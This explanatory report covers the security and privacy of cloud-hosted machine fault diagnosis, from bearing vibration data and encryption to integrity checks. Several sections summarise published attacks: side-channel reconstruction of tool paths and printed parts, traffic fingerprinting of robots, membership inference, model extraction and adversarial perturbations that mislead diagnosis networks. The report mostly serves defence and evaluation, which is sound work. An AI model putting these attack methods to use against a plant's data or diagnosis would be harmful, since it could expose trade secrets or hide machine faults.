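# Security and privacy of cloud-hosted machine diagnosis: protecting plant data and checking its shared use in time

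## What does a plant send to the cloud for machine diagnosis, and who handles it?

Machine diagnosis uses sensor readings to decide whether a machine has a fault, which fault it has, and how long it may still run. Factories and utilities apply it to motors, pumps, fans, compressors and gearboxes, mainly to avoid unplanned stops. Technicians once did much of this work with hand-held instruments. Today sensors often send vibration, current, temperature and process readings to a cloud platform, where a trained model checks them for faults and alerts the maintenance staff.

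Rolling bearings get the most attention because they fail most often. *Advancements in Induction Motor Fault Diagnosis and Condition Monitoring* (Hamani, Kuchar and colleagues, 2025) cites two industry estimates that attribute 41% and 42% of induction-motor faults to bearings. A pit in the steel causes a small knock each time a ball rolls over it, and the knocks repeat at a rate that depends on the shaft speed and the bearing's dimensions. An accelerometer can detect the knocks.

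Sending such readings to the cloud moves them from the plant's operational technology (OT), the computers, controllers and networks that run physical equipment, to computers run by other companies. The plant then depends on those companies for confidentiality, meaning that only those entitled to the data can read it or infer its content. It also depends on them for integrity, meaning that nobody can alter, lose or replace data or results without detection. The plant also needs the diagnosis in time to act on it.

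### From the accelerometer to the alert

For example, a three-axis vibration sensor on a motor housing may take 12,000 readings a second on each axis and record each one as a 16-bit number. The model processes one window of data at a time, here 2,048 consecutive readings per axis. Each window covers 0.17 seconds, or about five turns of a shaft running at 1,797 revolutions per minute.

Łuczak, Brock and Siembab (2023), in *Cloud Based Fault Diagnosis by Convolutional Neural Network*, built a small working version of the path these readings follow. A microcontroller fetched readings from the sensor's buffer and published them through MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol. MQTT relies on a broker, a server that receives messages under a named topic and passes each one to every client subscribed to that topic. A diagnosis program subscribed to the raw readings, classified the machine as normal,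 idle or faulty, and published the result on a second topic, with a probability for each state. Adding a database or a dashboard takes only one more subscription. Every subscriber to a topic sees its data, and a plant that does not run the broker does not control who subscribes.

An edge device, a computer in or near the plant that processes data before anything goes to the cloud, usually sits between the sensor and the broker. *AI and cloud computing integration for fault detection using deep learning models* (Wang, Wang and Yue, 2026) describes a design in which this device filters noise, rescales the readings and deals with missing values. The cloud then stores the result and runs an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal readings, so that a poor reproduction signals a fault. Once an edge device fills gaps, the cloud's record contains numbers that no sensor measured.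 A plant that may later have to prove what the sensor recorded should therefore protect the readings before the edge device processes them.

Amazon Monitron, a product of AWS (Amazon's cloud business), covers the whole path from sensor to technician. Battery-powered sensors send vibration and temperature readings over Bluetooth to a gateway, which forwards them over the plant's internet connection. A model trained for that machine analyzes them, and the technician gets a notification on a phone. The technician's feedback then goes back into the model. AWS warns that the service does not keep readings taken during a long internet outage, so a record can have gaps even without an attack.

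### What goes up, and how much of it

The example sensor produces 12,000 × 3 × 2 = 72,000 bytes a second, or 6.2 GB a day in 506,250 windows of 12,288 bytes each. A hundred such sensors would continuously fill a 58-megabit-per-second line. Few plants want to send that much, so what they send varies widely.

| What the plant sends | Per window or measurement | Per sensor per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every raw window, in binary | 12,288 bytes | 6.2 GB |
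| Every raw window, as text at up to 7 characters a reading | up to 43,008 bytes | up to 21.8 GB |
| Twenty computed features per window, 4 bytes each | 80 bytes | 40.5 MB |
| One raw window an hour | 12,288 bytes | 295 kB |
| Amazon Monitron, one measurement an hour | about 100 kB | about 2.4 MB |

Features are summary numbers such as the overall vibration level or the height of a peak in the spectrum. They save bandwidth, but calculating the more specialised ones requires the shaft speed and the bearing's geometry, so the plant must either send those details too or store them on the edge device. Some systems send images instead. Łuczak and colleagues turned six motion signals into six spectrograms, which show how the frequencies change over time, and merged them into one colour image for an image-recognition network. Images can take more space than the raw signal. An uncompressed image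 of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, a common input size, takes 150,528 bytes, twelve times the size of the raw window.

Maintenance records are tiny by comparison, but the model can hardly work without them. A note that a technician replaced the drive-end bearing on a given date helps explain the vibration recorded before the repair.

### Why use a cloud at all

The usual reasons for using the cloud are storage and computing power, and Wang and colleagues give both. Computing power is the weaker reason once a model has been trained. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) uses a diagnosis network with about 172,000 parameters, which takes up less than a megabyte. The last step recommended in *Multi-Fault Diagnosis Of Industrial Rotating Machines Using Data-Driven Approach* (Gawde, Patil and colleagues, 2022) is to convert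 the trained model to code for a microcontroller in the plant.

Pooled fault examples are harder to replace. A well-run plant sees few failures of any one kind, while a company that monitors thousands of similar machines sees many. Vieira and colleagues kept the amount of training data constant and varied only the number of different bearings it came from. Performance rose with the number of bearings. Recording the same few bearings for longer would not have given the same improvement. Pooling is therefore the best technical reason to use a cloud, but it also puts one plant's data beside its competitors'.

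### The Case Western bearings

Much of the research on diagnosis, including work on protecting it, relies on one public dataset. To make it, researchers at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio used electric sparks to erode pits of 0.007 to 0.040 inches into bearings. They then refitted the bearings to a 2-horsepower motor and recorded its vibration at loads from 0 to 3 horsepower, according to the university's *Bearing Data Center*. Its *Apparatus & Procedures* gives the sampling rate as 12,000 readings a second, with some recordings at 48,000. The example sensor also takes 12,000 readings a second, and 1,797 revolutions per minute is the speed of the healthy, unloaded motor in the university's *Normal Baseline Data*.

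The CWRU dataset covers few bearings. Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024), in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*, point out that it contains a single healthy pair, and that the experimenters reused each faulty bearing at every load. A ten-second recording yields about 58 windows of 2,048 readings. If a researcher shuffles those windows and sets some aside for testing, the same bearings appear in both training and testing, and the model can score well by recognising a bearing without having learned what a fault looks like. Splitting by load has the same problem. Rosa and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which accuracy over seven classes fell from 95% to 53% when the data were split by fault size, which keeps each faulty bearing in either the training set or the test set.

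A stricter split also leaves less variety to train on, which could itself lower the score. Vieira and colleagues therefore kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test recordings. They measured AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random example with a fault above a random one without it, so guessing scores 50%. The model scored 100% on bearings it had trained on, tested at new loads, and about 63% on new bearings. The test was harsh because each model had only three training recordings. With more training bearings and hand-designed features, an older method, the random forest, reached 85%. On a dataset from the University of Ottawa, the drop was smaller, from nearly 100% to between 87% and 90%.

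The flaw is nearly universal. Vieira and colleagues cite a review in which 40 of 41 studies on the Case Western data had it. In their own sample of 18 bearing papers from 2025, on various datasets, eight split at random, nine split by operating condition and one did not mention a split. A near-perfect score on the Case Western data is therefore weak evidence that a model will work on a new machine. In the same experiments, leakage also shrank the differences between methods because all the scores drifted towards 100%. A flawed test can therefore hide the accuracy lost by protecting a model, even when it compares protected and unprotected versions of the same model.

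### Who handles the data

Five kinds of company typically take part, though one firm may fill several roles and contracts differ.

| Party | Its part | What it can normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Owns the machine, runs the sensors and edge device | Its own readings and results, but seldom the model or other parties' copies |
| Machine builder | Made the machine, often sells remote maintenance | Readings from its machines at many customers, plus design data |
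| Platform vendor | Runs the broker, data store and model | Uploaded readings, results and technicians' feedback, across customers |
| Cloud provider | Rents out computers and storage | Traffic and file sizes, and the content too if it holds the keys or runs the model |
| Maintenance firm | Inspects and repairs | Alerts and repair history, sometimes raw signals |

AWS is both the vendor and the cloud provider for Monitron. Its terms allow it to use customers' data to improve Monitron and its other machine-learning products unless the customer opts out through AWS support. Until then, some of the data may also be stored in a different AWS region. The encryption that AWS promises doesn't prevent this, because it protects the data from outsiders rather than from AWS.

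The parties also change as vendors close services. Monitron no longer accepts new customers, though existing ones may continue, according to AWS's *What is Amazon Monitron?* Lookout for Equipment, which ran models on data from a customer's existing sensors, ended on October 7, 2026. AWS's *Preserve access and explore alternatives for Amazon Lookout for Equipment* recommends replacing it with the anomaly detection that AWS added to its IoT SiteWise platform in July 2025, or with ready-made products from partner companies. AWS (2025) also closed SiteWise's Monitor feature and Edge Data Processing Pack to new customers. IoT Events, which watched equipment for failures and triggered actions, had an end date of May 20, 2026, according to CRN's *AWS Ending Support For These 10 Services*. AWS's *Services in Full Shutdown* also lists IoT Analytics, which closed in December 2025, and the Quantum Ledger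 Database, which kept a history that customers could cryptographically check for completeness and closed in July 2025. A plant that wants to re-examine a diagnosis years later needs its own copy of the readings, the results and, if the vendor agrees, the model.

### Encryption, hashes and signatures

Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it. Encryption in transit protects data on the move, usually through TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages. TLS proves the server's identity to the device, but it proves the device's identity only if someone sets it up to do so, and otherwise the platform cannot verify which sensor sent the data. Encryption at rest protects stored files, and its value depends on who holds the key. The cloud still has to decrypt the window to run an ordinary model on it. Encryption in use aims to protect data during the calculation, either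 with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the computer's operator is not meant to read or change, or with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on data without decrypting it.

None of this proves to an outsider that a stored window is the original. A hash function can help. It turns data of any length into a short value, 32 bytes for the common SHA-256, that changes if even one bit of the data changes. The hashes for a day of the example sensor's windows take up 16 MB. They are useful only if the plant keeps them where the cloud cannot reach them, because anyone who can replace both a window and its hash can do so without leaving a trace.

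A message authentication code mixes a secret key into a similar calculation, so only someone with the key can produce a valid value. But the plant and the platform both hold that key, so either could have made the code, and it is useless in a dispute between them. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The edge device signs with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone, including an insurer or a court, can check the signature with the matching public key.

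Signing each window with a common elliptic-curve scheme, at 64 bytes per signature, adds 32 MB a day to the sensor's data. ML-DSA, a standard designed to withstand quantum computers, needs at least 2,420 bytes per signature, or 1.2 GB a day, a fifth of the size of the data. Signing a single hash that covers a whole minute of windows cuts the ML-DSA total to 3.5 MB a day.

The choice of scheme became more pressing in December 2026, when the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found weaknesses in some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had cited the findings in urging operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum methods, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses* (2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic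 cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the companies see no immediate threat to the public. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that they will withhold their methods and switch their own systems by mid-2027. Newer schemes can also have weaknesses. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, though no production system was at risk. Machines run for decades, so a plant should be able to re-sign old records when a scheme weakens.

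### Four things to check

Gawde and colleagues reviewed two decades of fault-diagnosis research and listed cloud computing among the open challenges, citing concerns about security, privacy and real-time performance. They concluded that it is necessary to "verify the dispersed resource sharing of critical industrial data" but gave no method for doing so. The phrase is too broad to test, but a plant can split it into four questions about its cloud.

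- Is the record intact? Signed windows settle this for anything the plant downloads again, but fetching 6.2 GB per sensor per day to look for one altered window is wasteful. A storage audit checks a cloud's copy without downloading all of it.
- Was the agreed diagnosis run? A vendor might use an older or cheaper model, or return "normal" without running anything. Its signature on the answer shows who sent it and nothing about how the vendor computed it.
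- Who used the data? Copying leaves the original unchanged, so hashes and signatures cannot detect it. Here a plant depends on usage control, meaning rules on what recipients may do with data and some means of enforcing them.
- Did the answer come in time? The plant needs a trustworthy time for the window and another for the alert, and a limit agreed beforehand.

A cloud can do well on one question and badly on another, for instance by storing every window faithfully but also using the windows to train a competitor's model. Some answers also depend on others, since proof that the agreed model ran is worth little if its input was not the window the sensor recorded. Even with satisfactory answers to all four questions, a plant could still miss a failing bearing, because an honest cloud may run the agreed model on time when that model's 100% score came from bearings it had already seen in training.

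## What can others learn from a plant's machine data?

Machine readings rarely contain names or prices, but they may contain information about production processes or proprietary technology. *Protecting Privacy in Federated Time Series Analysis* (Bachlechner, Hetfleisch and colleagues, 2024) describes this common concern for machines that stream readings to the company that built them, which uses the data to train maintenance models. Every customer has to trust the machine builder, and a leak there could reach the customers' competitors. Leaving names out of the readings does not help much, since the builder and the platform vendor know whose account the data came from.

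### From a vibration peak to a production figure

A vibration spectrum shows how strongly a machine shakes at each frequency. A rotor is never perfectly balanced, so it shakes its housing once per turn. A peak at 29.95 Hz therefore means 29.95 turns a second, or 1,797 revolutions a minute.

One window from the example sensor cannot give the speed that precisely, because the spectrum of 2,048 readings taken at 12,000 a second has steps of 5.86 Hz, or 352 revolutions a minute. Separating frequencies 0.05 Hz apart takes about 20 seconds of unbroken readings, or 117 windows. A plant that uploads everything provides such readings continuously. If it uploads only one window an hour, the recipient learns only whether the machine is running and roughly how fast.

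The speed also reveals the load, because an induction motor slows slightly as its load increases. The Case Western test motor turned at 1,797 revolutions a minute without a load and at about 1,730 when delivering 3 horsepower. This moves the peak from 29.95 to 28.83 Hz, a shift large enough to detect in one second of readings.

Changes in the readings over the day reveal still more. Suppose the vibration rises for 40 seconds while a tool cuts and falls for 10 seconds while a robot swaps the part. Anyone with the readings can count 72 cycles an hour and find when each shift starts, how long breaks last and every stoppage. Sending features instead of raw windows hides very little of this, because the overall vibration level, measured once per window, is enough to trace the cycle.

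To work out a plant's output from its machine cycles, an observer also needs to know how many parts each cycle makes, what share of them the plant scraps and which product was on the machine that day. A mould may make one part at a time or sixteen. To work out a conveyor's speed from its motor speed, the observer needs the gear ratio and the drum's diameter. With a 60-to-1 gearbox and a drum 0.3 metres across, a motor at 1,797 revolutions a minute moves the belt 28 metres a minute.

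Vibration data carries little information about materials, so a recipe is harder to infer from it than from temperature readings. A furnace's temperature curve shows how fast the plant heats a batch, how hot it gets and how long it stays there, which is most of a heat-treatment recipe for anyone who knows the alloy. Labels can supply some of the information that the readings lack, since an MQTT topic such as "line2/press4/oil-temperature" identifies the machine and the measurement.

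An outsider would have to find out the rest, but the machine builder already knows the gear ratio because it designed the gearbox, and the platform vendor may receive maintenance notes that mention the product.

### Tool paths from a condition-monitoring sensor

Researchers have gone further and tried to recover a machine's movements or the shape of the part it made. Of these studies, *Security Risks in Machining Process Monitoring* (Krupp, Stahlschmidt and Wehn, 2026) came closest to testing the kind of data that plants upload willingly. Krupp and colleagues tried to reconstruct the tool's path from recordings made in an earlier study of tool wear, which used three accelerometers on the spindle housing of a five-axis milling machine.

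In principle, integrating acceleration gives velocity, and integrating velocity gives position. In practice, a small constant error in the sensor produces a position error that grows with the square of time. Even with filters to limit this drift, double integration had a root mean square error of 274 mm on the simplest movement. Krupp and colleagues then trained LSTMs, neural networks designed for sequences, on 36 machining sequences for which the machine's controller had logged the true position. They tested them on 12 sequences from separate experiments.

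The best model's error was 4.77 mm on the first half of the tool's approach to the workpiece and 24.18 mm on the whole approach. It rose to 29.04 mm when the test included the spiral entry into the metal, and to 55.42 mm when it also included milling the pocket. The first half of the approach was nearly the same in every recording, so a model could get a low error there by learning the usual path. An error of 5.5 cm is too large for copying a precision part, but straight runs and turning points were still recognisable, which may be enough to guess the plant's cutting strategy.

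Krupp and colleagues expect better results from a model that predicts all three axes together. They tested one machine. An attacker would need logged positions from that machine or a similar one, which a machine builder could easily get.

The result depends on where the sensor sits. These accelerometers moved with the spindle, but the example sensor is bolted to a stationary motor housing, so it records no tool path. A plant with sensors on moving parts might be able to filter out the slow movements on the edge device and upload only the higher frequencies, if its diagnosis model can work with those. Krupp and colleagues did not test this. They recommend encrypting sensor data and transmitting it securely, which protects against an eavesdropper but not against a vendor entitled to read it.

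### Shapes from current, sound and magnetic fields

Motor current can reveal more than vibration, because in many machines the current controls the movement directly. A stepper motor turns by a fixed angle at each step in its supply current, so anyone who records the current can count the steps. In *Turning Hearsay into Discovery*, Dolgavin, Gatlin and colleagues (2025) describe how this improved attacks on desktop 3D printers. A 2016 attack based on sound identified the correct axis 78.35% of the time and had an average length error of 17.82% when reconstructing the outline of a key. A 2021 attack measured the current to each motor and recovered ten models with a spatial accuracy above 99%.

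Dolgavin and colleagues then attacked an industrial printer that fuses layers of polymer powder with a laser. They opened the machine and fitted 11 probes to the laser's supply, the boards that steer its two mirrors, and the motors. The laser signal showed when the machine was fusing powder, and the mirror signals showed where.

The researchers divided the original and reconstructed shapes into small cubes and compared them. For a gear, the reconstruction contained 90.29% of the true volume, but it also contained false material equal to 36.79% of that volume. For a simple test bar, combining three prints recovered 80.85% with 7.02% false material. The abstract reports 90.29% and 7.02% together, although they come from different objects. The researchers also used the original design to correct the proportions, reasoning that a dishonest manufacturer could measure the finished part with a caliper.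 A cloud vendor usually has no part to measure.

An eavesdropper near a machine can learn what it is doing from its sound and magnetic field, without access to the plant's data. Jamarani, Afroze and colleagues (2026), in *A Non-Line-of-Sight, Multi-Modality-based Side-Channel IP Theft Attack*, hid two phones 60 cm from a desktop 3D printer and recorded it with their microphones and magnetic sensors while a second, quieter printer ran beside it. A neural network recovered 98.89% of the printer's commands to within a preset tolerance. It recovered 98.05% to 98.35% for a gear, a set of turbine blades and a wrench when the phones were 65 and 70 cm from another printer of the same brand in a different room.

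Jamarani and colleagues also repeated the attack at a range of distances, with 12 prints at each. Accuracy was 98.0% at 70 cm, 92.4% at 75 cm, 78.8% at 100 cm and below 65% beyond 150 cm. Something other than distance probably also changed between 70 and 75 cm, because the reported signal-to-noise ratio fell by 6.3 decibels, while sound spreading through open air loses only about 0.6 decibels over those five centimetres. The attack would be harder on a factory floor with louder machines nearby.

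*QuietPrint* (2026) reports that researchers have also rebuilt printed shapes from the vibration of a printer's motors. Robot movements have proved harder to infer. Shah, Ahmed and Nagaraja (2022), in *Fingerprinting Robot Movements via Acoustic Side Channel*, recorded the sound of a small desktop arm with a phone 30 cm to 1 m away and identified single movements with about 75% accuracy. For whole warehouse tasks, such as packing or pushing, accuracy was a little over 60%. *WaveVerif* (2025) proposes that a robot's owner could use the same sounds to check that the robot did what its controller ordered.

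None of the phone attacks uses data that a plant uploads. The attack on the industrial printer is more relevant to plants, because a maintenance contract covering a machine's drives could involve uploading the same signals that Dolgavin and colleagues had to open the machine to get. The current of a drive that positions a tool may show the shape of the product, whereas a pump motor's current shows little beyond its load and running times.

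### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption in transit hides the readings from an eavesdropper, but not the time, destination or length of each message. *Residual Observability and Attack Detectability in Encrypted OPC UA Traffic* (Ha, Beuster and colleagues, 2026) examines what remains visible when messages are encrypted in OPC UA, a widely used standard for exchanging machine data. An observer can still measure traffic volume, packet sizes, timing and direction, and can read the labels that mark when connections open and close.

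To detect intruders, Ha and colleagues split about 42 hours of test traffic into five-second slices. Their four classifiers flagged 81% to 84% of the slices from attack periods and wrongly flagged about 5% of the normal ones. A spy could try the same statistics to learn about production, though Ha and colleagues did not test that.

In *Can You Still See Me?*, Shah, Ahmed and Nagaraja (2022) encrypted the commands to the same type of desktop robot arm with TLS and sent them over an emulated network. From the encrypted traffic, they identified single movements with about 60% accuracy and four warehouse tasks with 84% to 97%. Accuracy on single movements became nearly perfect when they added delays or dropped a tenth of the packets, which is suspicious because a worse connection should not normally make spying easier. They suggest that the disturbances made the timing of the movements more distinct.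 They also divided their samples between training and testing at random, so the classifier may have learned to recognise recording sessions, much as bearing models recognise individual bearings.

Tang, Barradas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic*, recorded 200 runs of a larger arm as it moved an object, poured water, turned on a switch or pressed a key. They identified the action with 97% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. They assumed the attacker owned an identical arm and knew that the target performed only those four actions.

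To defend the robot, Tang and colleagues padded every packet to a multiple of 800 bytes. This increased traffic about eightfold, and the classifier was still right about 70% of the time. Adding dummy packets and sending everything at a fixed rate cut accuracy to 31%, but with a bandwidth overhead of 478 times. The overhead was so high because the robot's commands could not be delayed, so the fixed rate had to match the fastest commands.

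The problem is much easier to fix for sensor uploads because they can usually wait. If the example sensor sends every raw window, it produces the same amount of data whether or not the machine is running, so an observer learns nothing from the volume. Leaks begin when the plant tries to save bandwidth, because readings from a stopped machine compress to fewer bytes, and an edge device that uploads only while the machine runs reveals the shift timetable. Messages of equal size sent on a fixed schedule prevent both leaks, and they add little traffic if the plant sends only features.

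If the platform sends a message only when it finds a fault, anyone watching the connection can tell that the plant has a problem. Sending messages of the same length at regular intervals, whether or not there is a fault, would hide this. The cloud provider can also see the sizes and upload times of encrypted files, so it helps to make the files the same size and upload them on a fixed schedule.

### What a finished model gives away

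The updates that sites exchange during joint training can leak information about the training data, and so can the finished model, even after the vendor has deleted the readings. The best-studied attack is membership inference, in which an attacker who has a record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. Models tend to make smaller errors on data they were trained on. To judge whether the error on a record is small enough to suggest this, the attacker trains substitutes called shadow models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group's errors on it are closer to the real model's.

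Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, tested whether an attacker could tell whose data had been used to train a model that predicts the next stretch of a brain recording or an electricity load. Each model trained on 14,881 overlapping windows of data from each of 20 people or electricity customers. The attacker combined the evidence from all of someone's windows to decide whether that person was in the training set. Against one type of model trained on brain recordings, several versions of the attack identified every participant without wrongly identifying anyone else. The attacks worked less well on electricity data, which was hourly and varied less between customers, and better on models trained on fewer people.

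The electricity data is the closer match to a plant's. Johansson and colleagues call the customers households, but they kept only those who, by their figures, used an average of 200 to 2,000 kilowatt-hours an hour. That is far more than any home uses, so many were probably businesses.

Bearing models might be more exposed to membership inference because they can score far better on bearings from their training data than on new ones, and the attack relies on this kind of gap. This is only a conjecture, since Johansson and colleagues tested no diagnosis models.

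The harm to a plant seems modest, because in these tests the attacker already had the readings. The attacker would learn that a certain vendor trained on them, which could identify the vendor's customers. The attack may be more useful to the plant itself, which always has its own readings and could test whether a vendor had trained on them in breach of the contract.

An attacker without the readings might try model inversion, which works backwards from a model's outputs to its inputs. According to *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), this does not recover particular training records. Inverting one medical model produced something like an average of different patients' genomes. Inverting a bearing diagnosis model should likewise give a typical fault spectrum. But if only one plant supplied examples of that fault, the spectrum would be an average of that plant's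 data alone.

Model extraction means copying a model by sending it inputs and training a new model on its outputs. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) points out that some models contain training examples, so a successful copy also reveals those examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, stores its training examples.

Takemura, Yanai and Fujiwara (2020), in *Model Extraction Attacks against Recurrent Neural Networks*, copied a model that predicts air quality from sensor readings. The original had trained on ten months of data and explained 89.9% of the variation in air quality. The copy explained 87.2% after training on three months of genuine readings and the original's predictions, so only part of its accuracy came from those predictions.

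Model extraction mainly harms the vendor, whose product is the model. It also puts the plant at risk indirectly, because an attacker with a good copy could keep altering a faulty signal until the copy classified it as healthy, then try the same signal on the real system.

### Is most sensor data worthless to outsiders?

A stranger could probably do nothing with most sensor data, as people who favour uploading freely often argue. Most condition-monitoring sensors sit on pumps, fans and motors that stay in one place, and a single window of data from one of them shows little more than a rough speed. The attacks on machines and robots all needed something extra, such as a matching machine, logged positions or the finished part.

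What the recipient can learn depends mainly on the type of sensor and how often the plant uploads.

| What the plant uploads | What a recipient could work out | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| One raw window an hour from a fixed motor | Whether it is running, and a rough speed | Many days of readings to see a shift pattern |
| Features from every window, fixed motor | Cycle times, breaks and stoppages | Parts per cycle, scrap rate, product |
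| Every raw window, fixed motor | The same, plus exact speed and load | Parts per cycle, scrap rate, product |
| Furnace temperatures | Heating steps and their duration | The material |
| Every raw window from a moving spindle | Rough tool movements, so far with errors of centimetres | Logged positions from a similar machine |
| Currents and control signals from positioning drives or lasers | The approximate shape of the part | Knowledge of how the signals map to movements |

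The argument is weaker for the last two rows, and it assumes that the recipient is a stranger. But the machine builder designed the machine, may have the same model in its own workshop, and can compare dozens of customers. If it knows that a customer's only press runs 22 hours a day, it knows how urgently that customer needs a spare part. A year of cycle times would help a buyer negotiate a price or a competitor estimate the plant's spare capacity.

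Some machine data also loses its value with age. Last year's stoppages are of little interest to anyone, but a tool path can stay valuable for as long as the plant sells the part. A plant that protects every pump as carefully as its milling spindles will put most of its effort into data that few people could use. It would do better to identify the few sensors that record how it makes its products, and to keep their raw readings on the edge device unless the diagnosis needs them.

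## How can the data or the diagnosis be falsified?

A plant can keep its readings private and still get a wrong diagnosis. Someone who wants to hide a fault, or fake one, can interfere at any step between the sensor and the technician's phone. Errors can also occur without an attacker, for example when a sensor comes loose.

Falsified data or diagnoses usually lead to a missed fault, where a bearing fails without warning, or a false alarm, where the plant stops a healthy machine. False readings damage equipment only through what people or automatic systems do, or fail to do, in response. If the same connection also carries commands to the machine, an attacker can cause damage directly.

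| Point on the path | What someone must control | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The sensor or its mounting (nothing, if it fails by itself) | Missed fault or false alarm |
| Edge device | Its software or its signing key | Missed fault or false alarm |
| Messages | The network or the broker | Missed fault, if old healthy readings replace new ones |
| Cloud records | An account that can change readings or machine details | Missed slow-growing fault, lost evidence |
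| Training data | Some of the pooled readings or their labels | Missed faults at every plant that uses the model |
| Model | The stored model, or the vendor's process for updating it | Missed faults or false alarms at many plants |
| Alert | The notification service or the alarm threshold | Missed fault |
| Remote commands | A login for remote access | Damage to equipment or stock |

### A signed reading can be false

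A valid signature proves where a reading came from but not that it is true. A loose accelerometer picks up less high-frequency vibration, which is where early bearing faults tend to show, but the edge device still signs its readings. If a technician refits the sensor to the wrong pump after a repair, its readings will be validly signed but will come from the wrong machine.

The plant itself may have a reason to falsify data, such as a warranty dispute, and it can sign any readings it likes because it controls the edge device. An intruder who takes over the device can do the same. Storing the signing key in a protected chip stops the intruder from copying it, but the intruder can still feed the chip false readings to sign.

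The best check on a reading is a second measurement of the same machine. The shaft speed in the vibration spectrum should match the speed that the motor's drive reports, and the load should match the current. An intruder who falsifies one of these values must falsify the others consistently to avoid detection. A technician can also compare the uploaded readings with those from a hand-held instrument, which requires a visit to the machine but doesn't rely on anything the intruder controls.

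An attacker without the key can still record an hour of signed readings from a healthy machine and replay them after the bearing starts to fail. TLS prevents this on the network link, but its protection ends at the broker, whose operator can repeat or drop messages. The edge device should therefore sign a counter and the time along with the readings. An eight-byte counter on every window adds 4 MB a day for the example sensor, and a gap in the count shows that messages are missing. The platform can also look for replays by searching for windows with identical hashes, because the noise in 6,144 readings from a running machine practically never repeats exactly.

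### Changing the answer without touching a reading

An intruder in the plant's cloud account may be able to falsify a diagnosis without altering any readings. If someone changes the recorded speed of a machine from 1,797 to 1,500 revolutions a minute, software that uses this speed to calculate how often a damaged bearing should knock will look for a frequency 17% too low and may miss the damage. The intruder could also raise the alarm threshold, which is simpler.

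This kind of tampering is a practical concern. In June 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and seven partner agencies warned that attackers had broken into and modified internet-exposed automatic tank gauges, which measure fuel levels and monitor for leaks. The agencies said such attackers could alter tank volumes and switch off alerts, and told owners to watch for changed alarm thresholds and tank labels. A plant that signs its readings should also sign its thresholds and machine details, and keep a copy of them elsewhere.

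A replaced model is harder to spot because vendors routinely update their models. A model that never reports one type of fault could go unnoticed for months, since such faults are rare. A plant can occasionally resend recordings of old faults to see whether the model still finds them.

Suppressing an alert takes even less effort, because a plant that receives no alert assumes that the machine is healthy. The regular status messages that hide faults from eavesdroppers also help against suppression. If the platform signs and numbers them, the plant can treat a missing message as a warning.

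### Small changes that fool a diagnosis model

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that changes a model's answer. Chen and Yan (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, tested such perturbations on six neural networks trained on the Case Western recordings. They used 12,000 readings a second and windows of 2,048 readings, like the example sensor. The networks sorted the windows into ten classes, one for healthy bearings and nine for faults of three sizes in three parts of the bearing. All six scored above 99% before the attack, but the training and test windows almost certainly came from the same bearings.

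Chen and Yan assumed that the attacker knew everything about the network, including its internal weights, and could therefore calculate which way to push each reading to increase the network's error. One push per reading produced wrong answers for 66% to 98% of the windows, depending on the network. Repeated smaller pushes produced wrong answers for 92% to 99.95%, so accuracy fell from above 99% to below 8%.

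Judging by Chen and Yan's figures, the changes seem perceptible, although they call them imperceptible. In the repeated attack, the original signal had four to eight times the energy of the change, so the change was 36% to 50% as large as the signal. In the single-push attack, it was 11% to 17% as large. They had also rescaled the signals to run from 0 to 1, which adds a constant offset. If they counted the offset as part of the signal, the change was even larger relative to the vibration alone.

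Many of the wrong answers would do little harm, because the technician would still get an alarm. Nine of the ten classes were faults, and the networks' mistakes clustered on four of those nine, so they typically mistook one fault for another.

To hide a fault, an attacker has to force the answer "normal". When Chen and Yan tried to force particular answers, the repeated attack succeeded on 0% to 31% of windows for five of the networks and on 97% for the sixth, AlexNet, a design originally for image recognition. They found it easy to make one fault look like another but hard to make a fault look normal. A platform can also check many windows, since the example sensor produces about 350 a minute. If the platform requires most of them to look normal, an attack that works on 31% would not hide the fault, unless it worked much better on that particular machine.

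AlexNet was the only one of the six networks without a normalisation step, which rescales each batch of signals to a common average and spread. Adding the step made AlexNet more robust, and removing it from the other networks made them more vulnerable. This defence is easy to add, but Chen and Yan tested it only against the same two attacks, and an attacker who knows about a defence can often get around it.

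Few attackers know a vendor's model in full. In *Evaluating practical adversarial robustness of fault diagnosis systems via spectrogram-aware ensemble method*, Kim and colleagues (2024) altered signals to fool one bearing-diagnosis network, then tried them on others. Their method fooled the other networks more often than standard attacks did, so testing with only the standard attacks overstates a model's robustness. *Black box adversarial examples via frequency distortion against fault diagnosis systems* also reports fooling various models without any information about them, by distorting parts of the signal's spectrum. Its tests used the Case Western bearing recordings and a new set from Dongguk University.

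Process data has the same weakness. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024) tried six attacks on three diagnosis networks, using the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use as a standard test. All three networks were highly vulnerable, and the five defences tried varied widely in effectiveness. *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* describes an attack on the same process data that alters a single variable, which one compromised sensor could supply. The study countered it with adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled examples of attacked data to the training set. This also improved the classifiers' accuracy.

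### Could someone do this to a real machine?

Chen and Yan mention that an attacker could apply a force to the sensor, but they altered only data files, where an attacker can set each reading separately. To do the same on a machine, the attacker would need a shaker that changes the vibration every 83 microseconds, and the metal would distort the vibration before it reached the sensor.

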